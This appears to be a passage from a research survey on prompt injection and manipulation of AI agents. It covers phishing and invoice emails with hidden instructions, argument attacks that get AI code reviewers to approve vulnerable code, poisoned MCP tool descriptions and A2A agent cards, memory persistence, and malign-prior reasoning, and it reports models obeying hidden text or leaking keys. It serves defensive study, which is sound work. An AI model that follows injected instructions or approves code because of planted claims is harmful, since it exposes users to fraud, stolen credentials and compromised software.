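### What attackers have tried by email

In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted people and their AI assistants at the same time (summarised in Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The email carried a password-protected attachment for the person to open. If the person overlooked the message, hidden text could make their assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. The assistant would then be helping with an ordinary phishing attack, even if it could only write summaries. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

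Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker.

Later that month another email security company, Sublime Security, observed an invoice fraud aimed partly at agents that can forward mail. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes it in detail. The emails, mostly sent to financial controllers, contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's organisation and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The sender also used invisible text to tell any agent reading the message to forward it, with the invoice attached, to what looked like the organisation's accounts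 payable address. An invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox might look as if the controller had approved it.

Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent does not describe a model forwarding the email or a company paying the invoice.

Scholten and Filar (2026) reported in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injections Sublime had encountered tried to make AI security tools classify malicious emails as harmless. Only a small part targeted agents that can act. An email from September 2025, disguised as a Booking.com invoice, used this method, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. In a related trick, phishers add irrelevant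 hidden text, such as a love story, to make an email seem innocent. A researcher named Wescott told IT Brew about a few dozen such cases in one week, but had not seen the trick work.

None of these reports on web pages and emails establishes that a real user's agent caused a loss. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection as of May. The true number could be higher, since a successful attack may leave little for the victim to notice. For example, a company that pays a false invoice may never check whether an assistant's summary helped persuade the employee to pay it. The evidence so far shows that criminals are experimenting with these attacks, but not how often they succeed.

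### The sixth quiz question

A document can also change what an agent does without telling it to disobey anyone. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) tested this with an algebra quiz. Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, each received a PDF and a request for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer, which software can read separately from the visible page, also contained a sixth question, $t^2 - 11t + 24 = 0$.

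Neither assistant added a sixth answer when given the ordinary version. Both correctly solved the hidden equation in the altered version, although they noted that it wasn't on the printed page. Claude said it had included the question for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to an AI as document content, not instructions, but it still answered the sixth question.

The text layer also contained more suspicious requests, including one for the solver's provider and version and another involving a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with these. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the results don't give a failure rate, but they show that an assistant can reject obvious injections and still let a document add to its task.

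The sixth question probably got through because it looked like part of the user's request. The user asked for answers to the quiz, and the document defined the quiz. An intruder who adds an item to someone's to-do list creates the same problem. The harm here was minor, and it is debatable whether the assistants made a mistake, since they told the user where the question came from. An extra item on a list of invoices to pay would matter more, especially if the agent paid it before reporting anything.

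### How one reading can affect later sessions

Many agents save notes to remember a user's preferences or continue a long project. In the earlier formula for an agent's actions, a new session starts with a new request $p$ and an empty record $\mathrm{Tr}$, but the memory $M$ carries over. A malicious document that has changed $M$ can therefore influence the new session even if the agent never opens the document again.

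This works only if the agent saves something from the document and a later session loads it. The saved note may not show where it came from. In the earlier example of the false administrator rights, the later session loads only a plain statement from the agent's own notes. Deleting the malicious document does not delete that note. The attacker can also benefit from tools the agent gained after reading the document.

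In 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave a simple demonstration of how injected instructions can survive a reset. They gave a model a small store for long-term memory and used an injection to make it save part of the injected instructions there. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation, which made it load the injection again.

False information from a fake site could reach other users through a shared knowledge base. Zscaler warns that an agent that mistakes the site for a real one could store the information where other AI systems later retrieve it. Zscaler's tests showed that some models accept the false claim, but they did not include later sessions, so they don't show whether it spreads.

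## Can code under review persuade an AI reviewer that it is safe?

Software projects increasingly use AI to review code from outside contributors. A contributor submits a pull request, a proposed code change with a description and short notes called commit messages. The AI reads all of it and recommends accepting or rejecting the change. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that about one in seven pull requests involved AI review by late 2025. If the contributor is an attacker, everything the AI reads about the change is untrusted content.

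Unlike a web page or an email, code contains text that has no effect on what the program does. Computers ignore comments, the notes that programmers leave for each other, and a program normally runs the same way if someone consistently renames its variables. Claims in the comments or the description therefore don't affect whether the code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers can exploit.

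A reviewer has good reason to read the author's explanation of a change. Deleting a permission check is dangerous in one project and harmless in another where a different component does the same check, and the explanation may be the quickest way to find out which case applies. But a reviewer that approves the change without comparing the explanation with the code has adopted the author's judgement rather than considered it.

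Text in code can also hijack a reviewer's actions through ordinary prompt injection, for example by making it run a command. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, mentions a case in which hidden instructions in comments made the coding assistant Copilot enable unsafe behaviour. A false claim, such as that another component already checks the input, can bias a verdict without any command. The reviewer still does the job it was given but reaches the wrong conclusion, and a filter that looks for injected instructions would find none in the claim.

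### How much an assurance changes the verdict

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested how easily a suggestion changes a model's judgement. They asked six models to look for vulnerabilities in 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. The task was the same in all five versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, one hinted that there might be a vulnerability, one asserted that a specific type was present, one hinted that the code was secure, and one asserted that the specific type was absent.

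The firm assurance that the code was safe had the largest effect:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged: told safe | Fixed files flagged: neutral prompt | Fixed files flagged: told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
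| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. The weaker hint that the code was secure cut detection to 74.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 14.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but lowered it by less than two percentage points for the other four models. Suggesting that a vulnerability was present made little difference except to Haiku, because the other models already flagged almost everything.

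That habit makes the high detection rates less impressive. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly as many fixed files as vulnerable ones, so a warning from it was almost no evidence of the known flaw. The assurance made it flag fewer files of both kinds but widened the gap between the two rates from about 2 to 21 percentage points. In a sample of 240 warnings about fixed files, a quarter were correct because they pointed to real bugs unrelated to the one the developers had fixed.

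### Arguing with the reviewer until it agrees

The assurances in that experiment were in the prompt, where an outside attacker usually can't write. The group next put such assurances in pull requests. It submitted changes that undid the fixes for 33 vulnerabilities in isolated copies of 20 open-source projects. Claude Code and CodeRabbit, two popular tools that these projects used, reviewed the changes. When the description listed only the changed files, the tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes.

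Template claims that the code was safe hardly helped the attacker. Researchers ran 264 tests using combinations of three templates, including appeals to authority and declarations that the code was correct. Only one test changed a rejection to an approval, and when that test was repeated five times, the reviewer rejected the code every time. Some claims made the reviewers suspicious. Claude Code, for example, remarked that real security engineers would not need to state their credentials in a comment.

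Arguments tailored to the change worked much better. A language model wrote a case for each change, and if the reviewer rejected the change, the model revised the case to answer the objections, up to ten times. Claude Code approved all 17 of the changes it reviewed, after at most four revisions, and CodeRabbit approved 15 of 16. Across both reviewers, four changes had passed without any argument, and persuasion overturned 28 of the 29 rejections. One description contained a bogus mathematical proof that the change could not bypass access controls, and Claude Code rated that change's security ten out of ten.

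This success seems to have depended on the attacker seeing the reviewers' objections. For each of the 17 changes that needed revision, the group also generated ten new descriptions without showing the attacker any objections. For seven of the changes, at least one description won approval, but none of those approvals held in all five repeat reviews. An attacker can collect objections privately by running a copy of the review tool, for under $2 per attempt, and then submit only the version that passed. In the Claude Code tests, the attacker and the reviewer used the same model, which might have made the arguments more convincing to the reviewer.

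### Why some studies find almost no effect

Thornton found that misleading comments made almost no difference to whether models detected vulnerabilities. The test used 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and compared detection without comments to detection with comments claiming, for instance, that a security team had approved the code. Across eight models, the change in detection ranged from a 4-point fall to a 5-point rise, and no change was statistically significant. With the comments, the models missed a total of 48 vulnerabilities they had found without them, but found 53 they had previously missed, which looks like random variation. However, with only 100 programs per model, the test could have failed to detect a real effect of about five points.

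*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects, although its attackers couldn't revise anything either. They also reversed old security fixes, but presented each code change with 15 different kinds of story. Eight AI reviewers judged about 1,000 of these pull requests once each. The most effective stories made claims the reviewers couldn't check, such as that the team had already approved the change or that another software package required it. With these two stories, the weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. They more often caught a false claim that the change included new tests, because they could see that it didn't.

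Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most changes regardless of the justification given. In about a quarter of its reviews, Opus 4.7 also pointed out the deception, for example by calling the justification fabricated. GLM-5, an open model, was less consistent. It approved some changes that came with a claim of prior approval, but rejected over 80% of those same changes when they came with a different justification.

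The benchmark probably makes reviewers look worse than they are, because Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano in a first round. Both models were also among the eight reviewers then tested.

Still, this selection doesn't explain why the story mattered so much here and so little in Thornton's test, but the difference in tasks probably does. Thornton asked models to identify vulnerabilities and counted an answer as correct if it contained a keyword for the right one. Melo and colleagues asked models for a general review without mentioning security, and recorded whether they approved or rejected the change. Their reviewers often noticed that a security check was gone, repeated the author's explanation that the check was redundant, and approved the change. A model that did this might pass Thornton's test and fail theirs. Persuasion may therefore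 have less effect on whether a reviewer notices a problem than on whether it rejects the change because of it.

### When the attacker rewrites the code

An attacker who reads the reviewer's objections can also change the program. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 159 past vulnerabilities, each with a program that exploits it. After a rejection, an attacking agent fixed the problem the reviewer had described but tried to leave the code exploitable in another way. An attack succeeded only if the reviewer approved the code within five rounds and an exploit still worked on it. The reviewers could run the code themselves.

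The group compared this with three attacks that change only text:

| What the attacker changes, in up to five reviews | Success against Claude Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The code, using the reviewer's objections | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| The description, using the objections | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| The story, chosen from five fixed ones | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| A comment, using the objections | 1.3% | 1.3% |

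The attack success rate against Sonnet 5 rose to 44.0% when the attacker could revise the code, revise the description and reply to the reviewer. Compared with revising the code alone, adding only description changes or only replies made no statistically significant difference.

The 8.2% for revised descriptions is far below the 17 out of 17 that Alexopoulos and colleagues achieved against Claude Code with essentially the same method. The limit of five reviews can't explain the gap, because five would have been enough for all 17. Gong and colleagues used newer models, told them to inspect every part of a change independently, and let them execute code, which the earlier study did not allow. The vulnerabilities were also different. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but the better results of the strongest models in the other experiments suggest that the choice of model accounts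 for part of the gap.

### Notes to AI analysts in real malware

Criminals have also begun to address the AI systems that inspect their code. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts for tunnelling internet traffic that customers had uploaded to run on the company's network. The scripts contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare's researchers found them in March 2026 during routine analysis.

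Cloudflare then added similar comments to 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive and tested seven unnamed models. Twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. For the other six, the change ranged from a 5-point fall to a 10-point rise. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven detected more of the scripts than with none, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

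According to Cloudflare, the comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file. Detection averaged 53.3% in that group, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. File size may explain much of the gap. The models flagged only 17.6% of scripts over 3 megabytes even without added comments, and a few comments are a tiny share of a file that large. When Cloudflare grouped the scripts by size, adding 20 comments changed detection by at most about 7 percentage points in either direction. Hiding a few harmful lines in a large, legitimate software library was more effective at avoiding detection than any assurance that the code was safe.

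Attackers can also try to stop the analysis altogether. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) describes malware that the security companies Socket and Endor Labs disclosed in June 2026. It came in packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and stole developers' credentials for cloud services. The malicious script began with 99 lines of comments about biological and nuclear weapons. Many models refuse to discuss such subjects, so a scanner built on one might stop before reaching the harmful code. If the system around the scanner treats a refusal as the end of the analysis, that code is never checked. The article doesn't name a scanner that failed on this malware.

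### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to delete comments before the model sees the code, as Cloudflare recommends. When Thornton tested this, detection rose by 3 to 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but fell from 93% to 89% for DeepSeek Chat. Thornton concludes that weaker models need the context that comments provide. The evidence for this is thin, because the runs with comments removed covered several kinds of misleading comment and the baseline covered only one. But deleting comments does remove some useful information. For example, a comment stating that only administrators may call a function can help a reviewer notice that the code lets everyone call it.

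Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, so that a reassuring name can't influence the model. This too has a drawback, since reviewers use names to understand what each value is supposed to be.

A stricter version hides everything the author says about the change. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the description, the number of malicious changes approved fell from 17 to 5 for Claude Code and from 15 to 11 for CodeRabbit. When they also removed commit messages and comments, the tools approved only the four changes that had passed without any persuasion. However, they tested this only on malicious changes, so they didn't measure how it would affect honest contributors. A reviewer without a description may struggle to judge whether a change does what its author intended. Hiding text also does little against an attacker who rewrites the code. When Gong and colleagues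 kept a neutral description fixed and allowed only code revision, the attack still succeeded 33 times against Sonnet 5.

Melo and colleagues would keep the code author's claims but have the reviewer list them and check each one against the code, the tests and the project's history. This works only if the check is reliable. In one of the successful attacks on CodeRabbit, the tool searched a file for a call to a function that makes text from users safe to display. It found the call in a comment, where the attacker had put it, and withdrew its objection, although the program never ran that call.

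Comments in the code can't change what happens when a reviewer runs it, but running it only provides evidence about the cases someone thinks to test. The reviewers in the study by Gong and colleagues could run code and still approved vulnerable changes. The group later repeated the 33 successful attacks on Sonnet 5, this time giving the reviewer the original exploit and telling it to run the exploit before approving anything, and it caught 29. Real reviewers rarely have such an exploit for an unknown flaw, and even with one, this reviewer failed when its tests missed a route to the vulnerability or when it lacked the software to run them. Reviewing the 33 cases cost $73, compared with $12 for the standard review. Running a stranger's code also requires an isolated environment, since the code may be harmful.

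Static analysis examines code by fixed rules without running it, and assurances in comments or descriptions don't affect those rules. It can also check a file that a language model refuses to read. Only one attack failed against CodeRabbit in all ten revisions. It used a function that executes text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged that function every time, regardless of the description, which suggests that a rigid rule can be useful.

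Thornton gave models the warnings from static analysis tools and asked them to verify each one. Detection reached 96.9%, the highest of the four defences tested, and the models found 47% of the vulnerabilities they had previously missed. This test favoured the method, since Thornton had confirmed in advance that static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the set. On the 33 attacks from Gong and colleagues, a reviewer that had to resolve static analysis warnings caught 20 for $50. A reviewer instructed to check whether each revision removed the underlying security problem caught 23 for $52. When the reviewer was switched to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, it caught 18 for $96.

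Some of these catches may be luck. The group chose the 33 attacks because the standard reviewer had approved them, and the same reviewer might have rejected some of them on a second try. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, only 66 to 76% of repeat reviews confirmed an approval. The stricter reviewers didn't seem to become too strict, though, since they approved the developers' genuine fixes for all 33 vulnerabilities.

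A project can also tell contributors less about why it rejected a change. Against Sonnet 5, code revision succeeded in 11.9% of cases when the attacker learned only the verdict, and in 20.8% when it also learned the location of the problem and got an explanation. But honest contributors need explanations too. In a study of 100 rejected patches cited by Gong and colleagues, coding agents fixed 21% after receiving an explanation and 8% after receiving only the verdict. Withholding explanations also fails if attackers can run the same review tool themselves and read its objections.

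## How can tools and other agents mislead an AI by describing themselves?

An agent choosing a tool usually can't compare the tool's description with its code, as an AI reviewer can with a contributor's claims. The agent sees only what the tool's author wrote about it, and the code often runs on the author's server. Two standards deliver such descriptions to agents.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect models to tools. Tool providers run programs called MCP servers. The user's application requests a list of tools from each connected server and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs it accepts. The application then adds all of this to the model's input, typically in the system prompt (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MCP-ITP*). The model reads the list and decides which tool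 to call.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, does something similar for whole agents. An agent's operator uses a standard web address to publish an "agent card", a file that gives the agent's name, description, skills and contact address. An orchestrator (an agent that delegates parts of its work) fetches the cards of possible helpers and adds their text to its model's input. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that the orchestrator then chooses a helper without human review. The helper may later pass on untrusted data as a request, but its card can do harm before the helper has done any work.

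### Why a description is dangerous before anyone uses the tool

A tool's description is normally in an agent's input from the first step of every task, even tasks unrelated to the tool, whereas a malicious web page affects an agent only once the agent opens it. The description also reaches the planner, the model that chooses the actions. A developer can keep emails and web pages away from the planner but still has to tell it which tools exist. If the developer copies the descriptions from outside servers, untrusted content gets into the planner's input anyway. If the copies go into the system prompt, even a model that read every role label correctly would treat them as the developer's words.

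Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38* that the Model Context Protocol does not check the content of tool descriptions. Under the protocol's specification (2025), applications should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and must get the user's consent before calling any tool. But by the time the user sees the consent request, the model has already read the descriptions and chosen a tool.

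A malicious description can give the model an instruction, change how the model uses someone else's legitimate tool, or make the model choose the attacker's tool over competing ones.

### Instructions in a description

In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a stock-price tool whose description claimed that it would work only if the agent first read and copied a configuration file and altered another file. When a user asked for Meta's share price, the agent did this and then gave the price. The software around the agent asked for confirmation before deleting files or running code, but not before reading, copying or creating files, so an attacker could do a lot without triggering a confirmation request.

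### Misusing an honest tool

A malicious tool's description can mislead an agent even if the agent never calls the tool. In an example from MCP-ITP, a user asks an agent to read a file. The malicious tool's description leads the agent to call a legitimate file-writing tool instead and change the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. A monitor that watches only the malicious tool would miss this, because the agent never calls it. The description can also present the tool as a set of background rules for the other tools, and *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) includes this version among its test cases.

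MCP-ITP writes these descriptions automatically. One model writes five versions at a time for up to three rounds, a second model tests whether they mislead an agent, and a third tries to detect them. Li and colleagues compared the results with handwritten descriptions on 548 cases based on real MCP servers. The automated descriptions raised the attack success rate from 48.2% to 84.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 59.5% to 82.9% on o1-mini, but only from 46.0% to 47.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are all old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

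Reasoning before answering made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable. The attack succeeded against Qwen3-32B in 69.9% of cases with reasoning on and 28.8% with it off, and the smaller and larger versions showed the same pattern. Perhaps reasoning about its tools' stated requirements makes a model more likely to comply with a false one.

### Winning the choice between tools

A tool's description can lead an agent to choose that tool even if it contains no instructions. *BiasBusters*, an earlier study cited in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026), found that models strongly favour tools whose descriptions match the request. An attacker can easily write such a description.

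*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested what makes a model choose an attacker's tool. The researchers gave an agent an honest tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and one from an attacker's server. The attacker's tool had either the same name as the honest tool or an unrelated one, and its inputs were either the same or different. Its description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a version of the original with added claims such as official approval. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations 50 times on each of five models.

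When the attacker copied a tool's name, description and inputs, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's tool every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% of runs and asked for clarification in the rest. When the attacker copied the name and description but the inputs didn't fit the task, no model chose the attacker's tool.

The 100% figures could reflect a habit, such as always picking the later tool in the list, rather than a preference for the attacker's tool, because the two tools looked identical. The runs in which the attacker's tool had an unrelated name are better evidence of persuasion. When that tool had matching inputs and an exact copy of the description, only DeepSeek V3 chose it, in 22% of runs. Adding claims of approval raised DeepSeek V3's rate to 50%, and the rates for Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5.4 from zero to 42%, 20%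 and 4%. In a follow-up with five unrelated names, GPT-5.4's rate varied a lot with the name and averaged 25%. Claude still never chose the attacker's tool, but it sometimes asked which one to use.

Guo and colleagues tested two simple claims on four tools, with ten runs for each. When the attacker wrote in a tool's description that the original tool was out of date, the agent switched to the attacker's tool in 80 to 100% of runs. The rate was 50 to 90% when the attacker merely called its own tool the best option. An agent choosing at random between two similar tools would pick the attacker's half the time, so the lower rates are weak evidence that this claim had an effect.

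### An attacker with no access to the target

The attacker in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* knew which tool to imitate. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) studies an attacker who can't send the target agent questions and doesn't know its instructions, its users' requests or its exact set of tools.

The attacker practises on a substitute model, Llama 3.3 70B. A small model rewrites an honest tool's description for use by the malicious tool, and the substitute then chooses among the honest tool, the malicious one and several others. The small model revises the description using examples of versions that worked and versions that failed. It also favours text that a language model can easily predict, since natural wording arouses less suspicion. The attacker can then publish the tool in a public directory.

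The group calls this method TSA, for tool-spoofing attack, and compared it with four earlier ones. One puts an instruction inside a tag marked "important", GAPMA rewrites descriptions in the style of advertising, AMA searches for attractive descriptions, and ToolHijacker optimises explicit demands to select the tool. Success here means that the agent chose the malicious tool over the honest one it imitated, with ten tools available:

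| Attack | Success on Llama 3.3 70B | Success on GPT-5 | Flagged by a detector built on a language model | Average rank given by people (1 = most suspicious, 6 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Important" tag | 48.2% | 42.6% | 90.1% | 2.57 |
| GAPMA | 43.3% | 36.2% | 0.1% | 3.90 |
| AMA | 73.1% | 67.4% | 0% | 3.81 |
| ToolHijacker | 75.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 2.68 |
| TSA | 88.7% | 92.1% | 0% | 4.00 |

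People gave the honest description an average rank of 4.03, almost the same as TSA's. The GPT-5 figure is the better test of an attacker without access to the target model, because TSA's search used Llama. Across four models that played no part in the search, TSA's success rate averaged 81.9% on two benchmarks. Competition from honest tools reduced the success rate only moderately, to 75.9% when three of them could do the job.

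Dai and colleagues measured only which tool the agent chose, and they built no harmful tools. But some attacks can succeed once the agent chooses the tool, because the agent sees only what the tool returns. A tool could do its job properly while secretly keeping the data it receives.

### From being chosen to taking control

*A2M*, short for "Attraction-to-Manipulation", also tries to control the agent after it calls the tool. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind MCP-ITP, first generate tool names and descriptions that appeal to authority, urgency, completeness, efficiency or security. They keep the ones that attract calls, then optimise the text the tool returns. After a failed attempt, one model diagnoses the failure from the record of what the agent did and another rewrites the tool, for up to ten rounds. The attacker knows the task and can run the target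 model or a similar one privately.

The group optimised and tested the attack against GLM-4.6 on a benchmark of 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools. GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool in an average of 93.6% of tasks. The attack stole a secret key in 65.9% of tasks, changed the agent's configuration in 64.3% and made the task fail in 92.9%, an average success rate of 74.4%. When the goal was to waste money, the attack raised the cost of a task to 32.4 times normal.

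The 93.6% figure includes calls to the malicious tool even when the agent also used an honest one, so it doesn't measure how often the malicious tool replaced honest ones. Without any attack, GLM-4.6 completed only 68.3% of the tasks, so some of the failures attributed to the malicious tool may have happened anyway.

Good descriptions alone achieved much less. The same model called tools with AMA's descriptions in 73.8% of tasks, but the attacks succeeded in only 4.9%. The comparison favours A2M because the researchers gave AMA's tools a fixed return text. A genetic search, which could also revise the returned text but didn't diagnose its failures, got its tools called in 86.8% of tasks and succeeded in 21.7%.

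The attack also partly transferred to four other models without further optimisation. They called the tool in 63.6% of tasks on average, but the attack's mean success rate fell to 24.5%. GPT-5 called the tool in 65 to 76% of tasks, depending on the goal, but never leaked the key or changed its configuration. A description that gets one model to call a tool therefore tends to work on others, though the text that makes that model carry out the attack often doesn't.

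### What a signed agent card proves

A2A lets an operator sign an agent card. The signing software converts the card to a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same text, then computes a signature from that text with the operator's private key. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how a client fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone changed the card after it was signed.

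Signing an agent's card, which is its description of itself, protects against attackers who replace the card. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, such an attacker could redirect requests to another computer or remove the requirement to log in. But signing and checking are both optional in AG2, and the check is of little use unless the client knows whose key to expect.

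A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this text, not that the text is true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still exaggerate its agent's abilities or contain instructions for the orchestrator. A fraudster can also produce a valid signature by signing a fraudulent card with their own key.

Knowing who made a tool solves part of the problem. If a user wants a particular company's tool and the application enforces that choice, a copy with the same name from another server can't replace it. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend binding tools to verified providers for this reason. This doesn't stop a stranger from offering a tool under their own name with a highly persuasive description. MCP also doesn't require servers to prove their identity, as Shen and colleagues note.

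### Vetting descriptions

Someone therefore has to judge the content of the descriptions. Guirao Aguilera's group searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people read all of them and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency service and contained an instruction to recommend that service first. The group did not test whether any orchestrator followed the instruction.

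The group then had nine language models judge the same cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 bad cards but also 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 129 harmless cards, so a network that relied on it would shut out nearly half of its honest members. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two harmless cards but missed five bad ones.

The researchers also took 60 of the harmless cards and made ten altered copies of each, using a different kind of attack for every copy. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered copies and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. The weakest model, Mistral Nemo, caught 33.7%. Nobody revised a card after a judge rejected it, so these attacks were not adaptive. MCP-ITP did revise its descriptions against a detector, and detection fell as low as 0.3% in one setting. The malware detectors that Dai and colleagues tried on TSA caught at most 4.25% of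 its descriptions, and a small model that checked A2M's tools flagged at most 32.5%.

Misleading descriptions are hard to screen out partly because a description can lead an AI to choose a tool or agent without containing anything clearly wrong. Honest companies also call their products reliable and complete, so a vetting rule strict enough to exclude every such claim would exclude a lot of ordinary marketing.

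Rewording descriptions before the model sees them is gentler, but it leaves most of the claims in place. Across five models, it reduced calls to A2M's tools only from 80.7% to 72.5%. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) proposes replacing the tool author's description with a trusted, generated one. This could remove false claims if the new description doesn't rely on what the tool author says.

### Approved lists, pinned descriptions and trials

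A stricter approach is to let agents use only tools and other agents on a fixed, approved list. This stops unknown attackers, however good their descriptions are, because the planner never reads them. However, new providers can't compete until someone has reviewed them. Two people managed to read 310 agent cards, but reviewing the thousands of existing MCP servers would be harder. It is harder still to review tools that web pages offer while an agent is browsing, which *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies. An approved list would have to exclude those tools or approve their sites in advance.

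A list of approved providers also makes its members more attractive targets. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into an approved provider inherits the trust placed in it. Trusted providers can also face fewer checks. For example, the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) suggests that an application might skip the confirmation step for a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only. If that label is false, the tool can make changes without anyone approving them.

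A provider can also offer an accurately described tool, wait until people have installed it, and then change the description. This attack, called a "rug pull", worked in eight of ten runs in the tests by Guo and colleagues. An application can prevent it by pinning the description, which means storing the approved text and blocking the tool if the text changes. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision should make this check simpler, because a server's list of tools is no longer allowed to vary between connections, though it can still vary with the user's permissions.

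Pinning tool descriptions slows honest providers down, since even a corrected spelling mistake needs a new approval. Users who see many such requests may stop reading them. Pinning also doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, or a server that changes what the tool does without changing its description.

An agent could instead choose tools by how well they perform in trials, so that claims like "the best option" would no longer help a tool get chosen. New tools would need trials to build a record, and someone would have to pay for those trials and run them in isolation. But trials mainly measure quality, because an outside server's hidden actions don't appear in its answers. A weather tool with accurate forecasts would pass every trial even if its operator sold users' locations.

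## Can simulating or reasoning about an adversary change the one who reasons?

An AI that handles untrusted content may have to think about whoever wrote it. An assistant that suspects the supplier's email is a fraud could work out what the sender wants, or draft the message the sender will probably send next. A far more capable AI might simulate the sender's thinking in detail. In each case the AI itself generates the adversary's side of the exchange, so a filter on incoming text would not check it.

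An AI that reasons about an adversary from outside produces statements about them, for example that the sender wants the contract folder and will probably invent a deadline. Such a statement can influence the AI when its choice depends on how it expects the adversary to act. If an AI gives in whenever it expects someone to carry out a threat, an adversary who knows this has a reason to make threats.

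When a language model predicts a fraudster's next email by writing it, the email becomes part of the context that shapes everything the model writes afterwards. Models also often infer who is speaking from the style of the text. A person or a program may also act on the predicted email.

If a simulation of a fraudster were detailed enough to act as the fraudster, it would choose its output to serve the fraudster's goals. It could affect the world only through the output that the reasoner reads and uses. A model can write a villain's dialogue without running such a simulation, but the distinction is not sharp, because accurately predicting a clever schemer may require reproducing some of the scheming.

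### The malign prior argument

The most developed argument that a reasoner could be misled from inside its own predictions concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. This predictor treats every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives short programs more weight than long ones. These weights form the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. If $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, the probability of a string of data $x$ is

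$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

To predict the next bit, the predictor compares $P(x0)$ with $P(x1)$. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs have reproduced all the data so far, and one is three bits shorter. The shorter one has eight times the weight of the other, so it accounts for 8/9 of the next prediction.

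In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that much of this weight could go to programs containing intelligent beings, who might use it against anyone relying on the predictor. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) fills in the steps of his argument.

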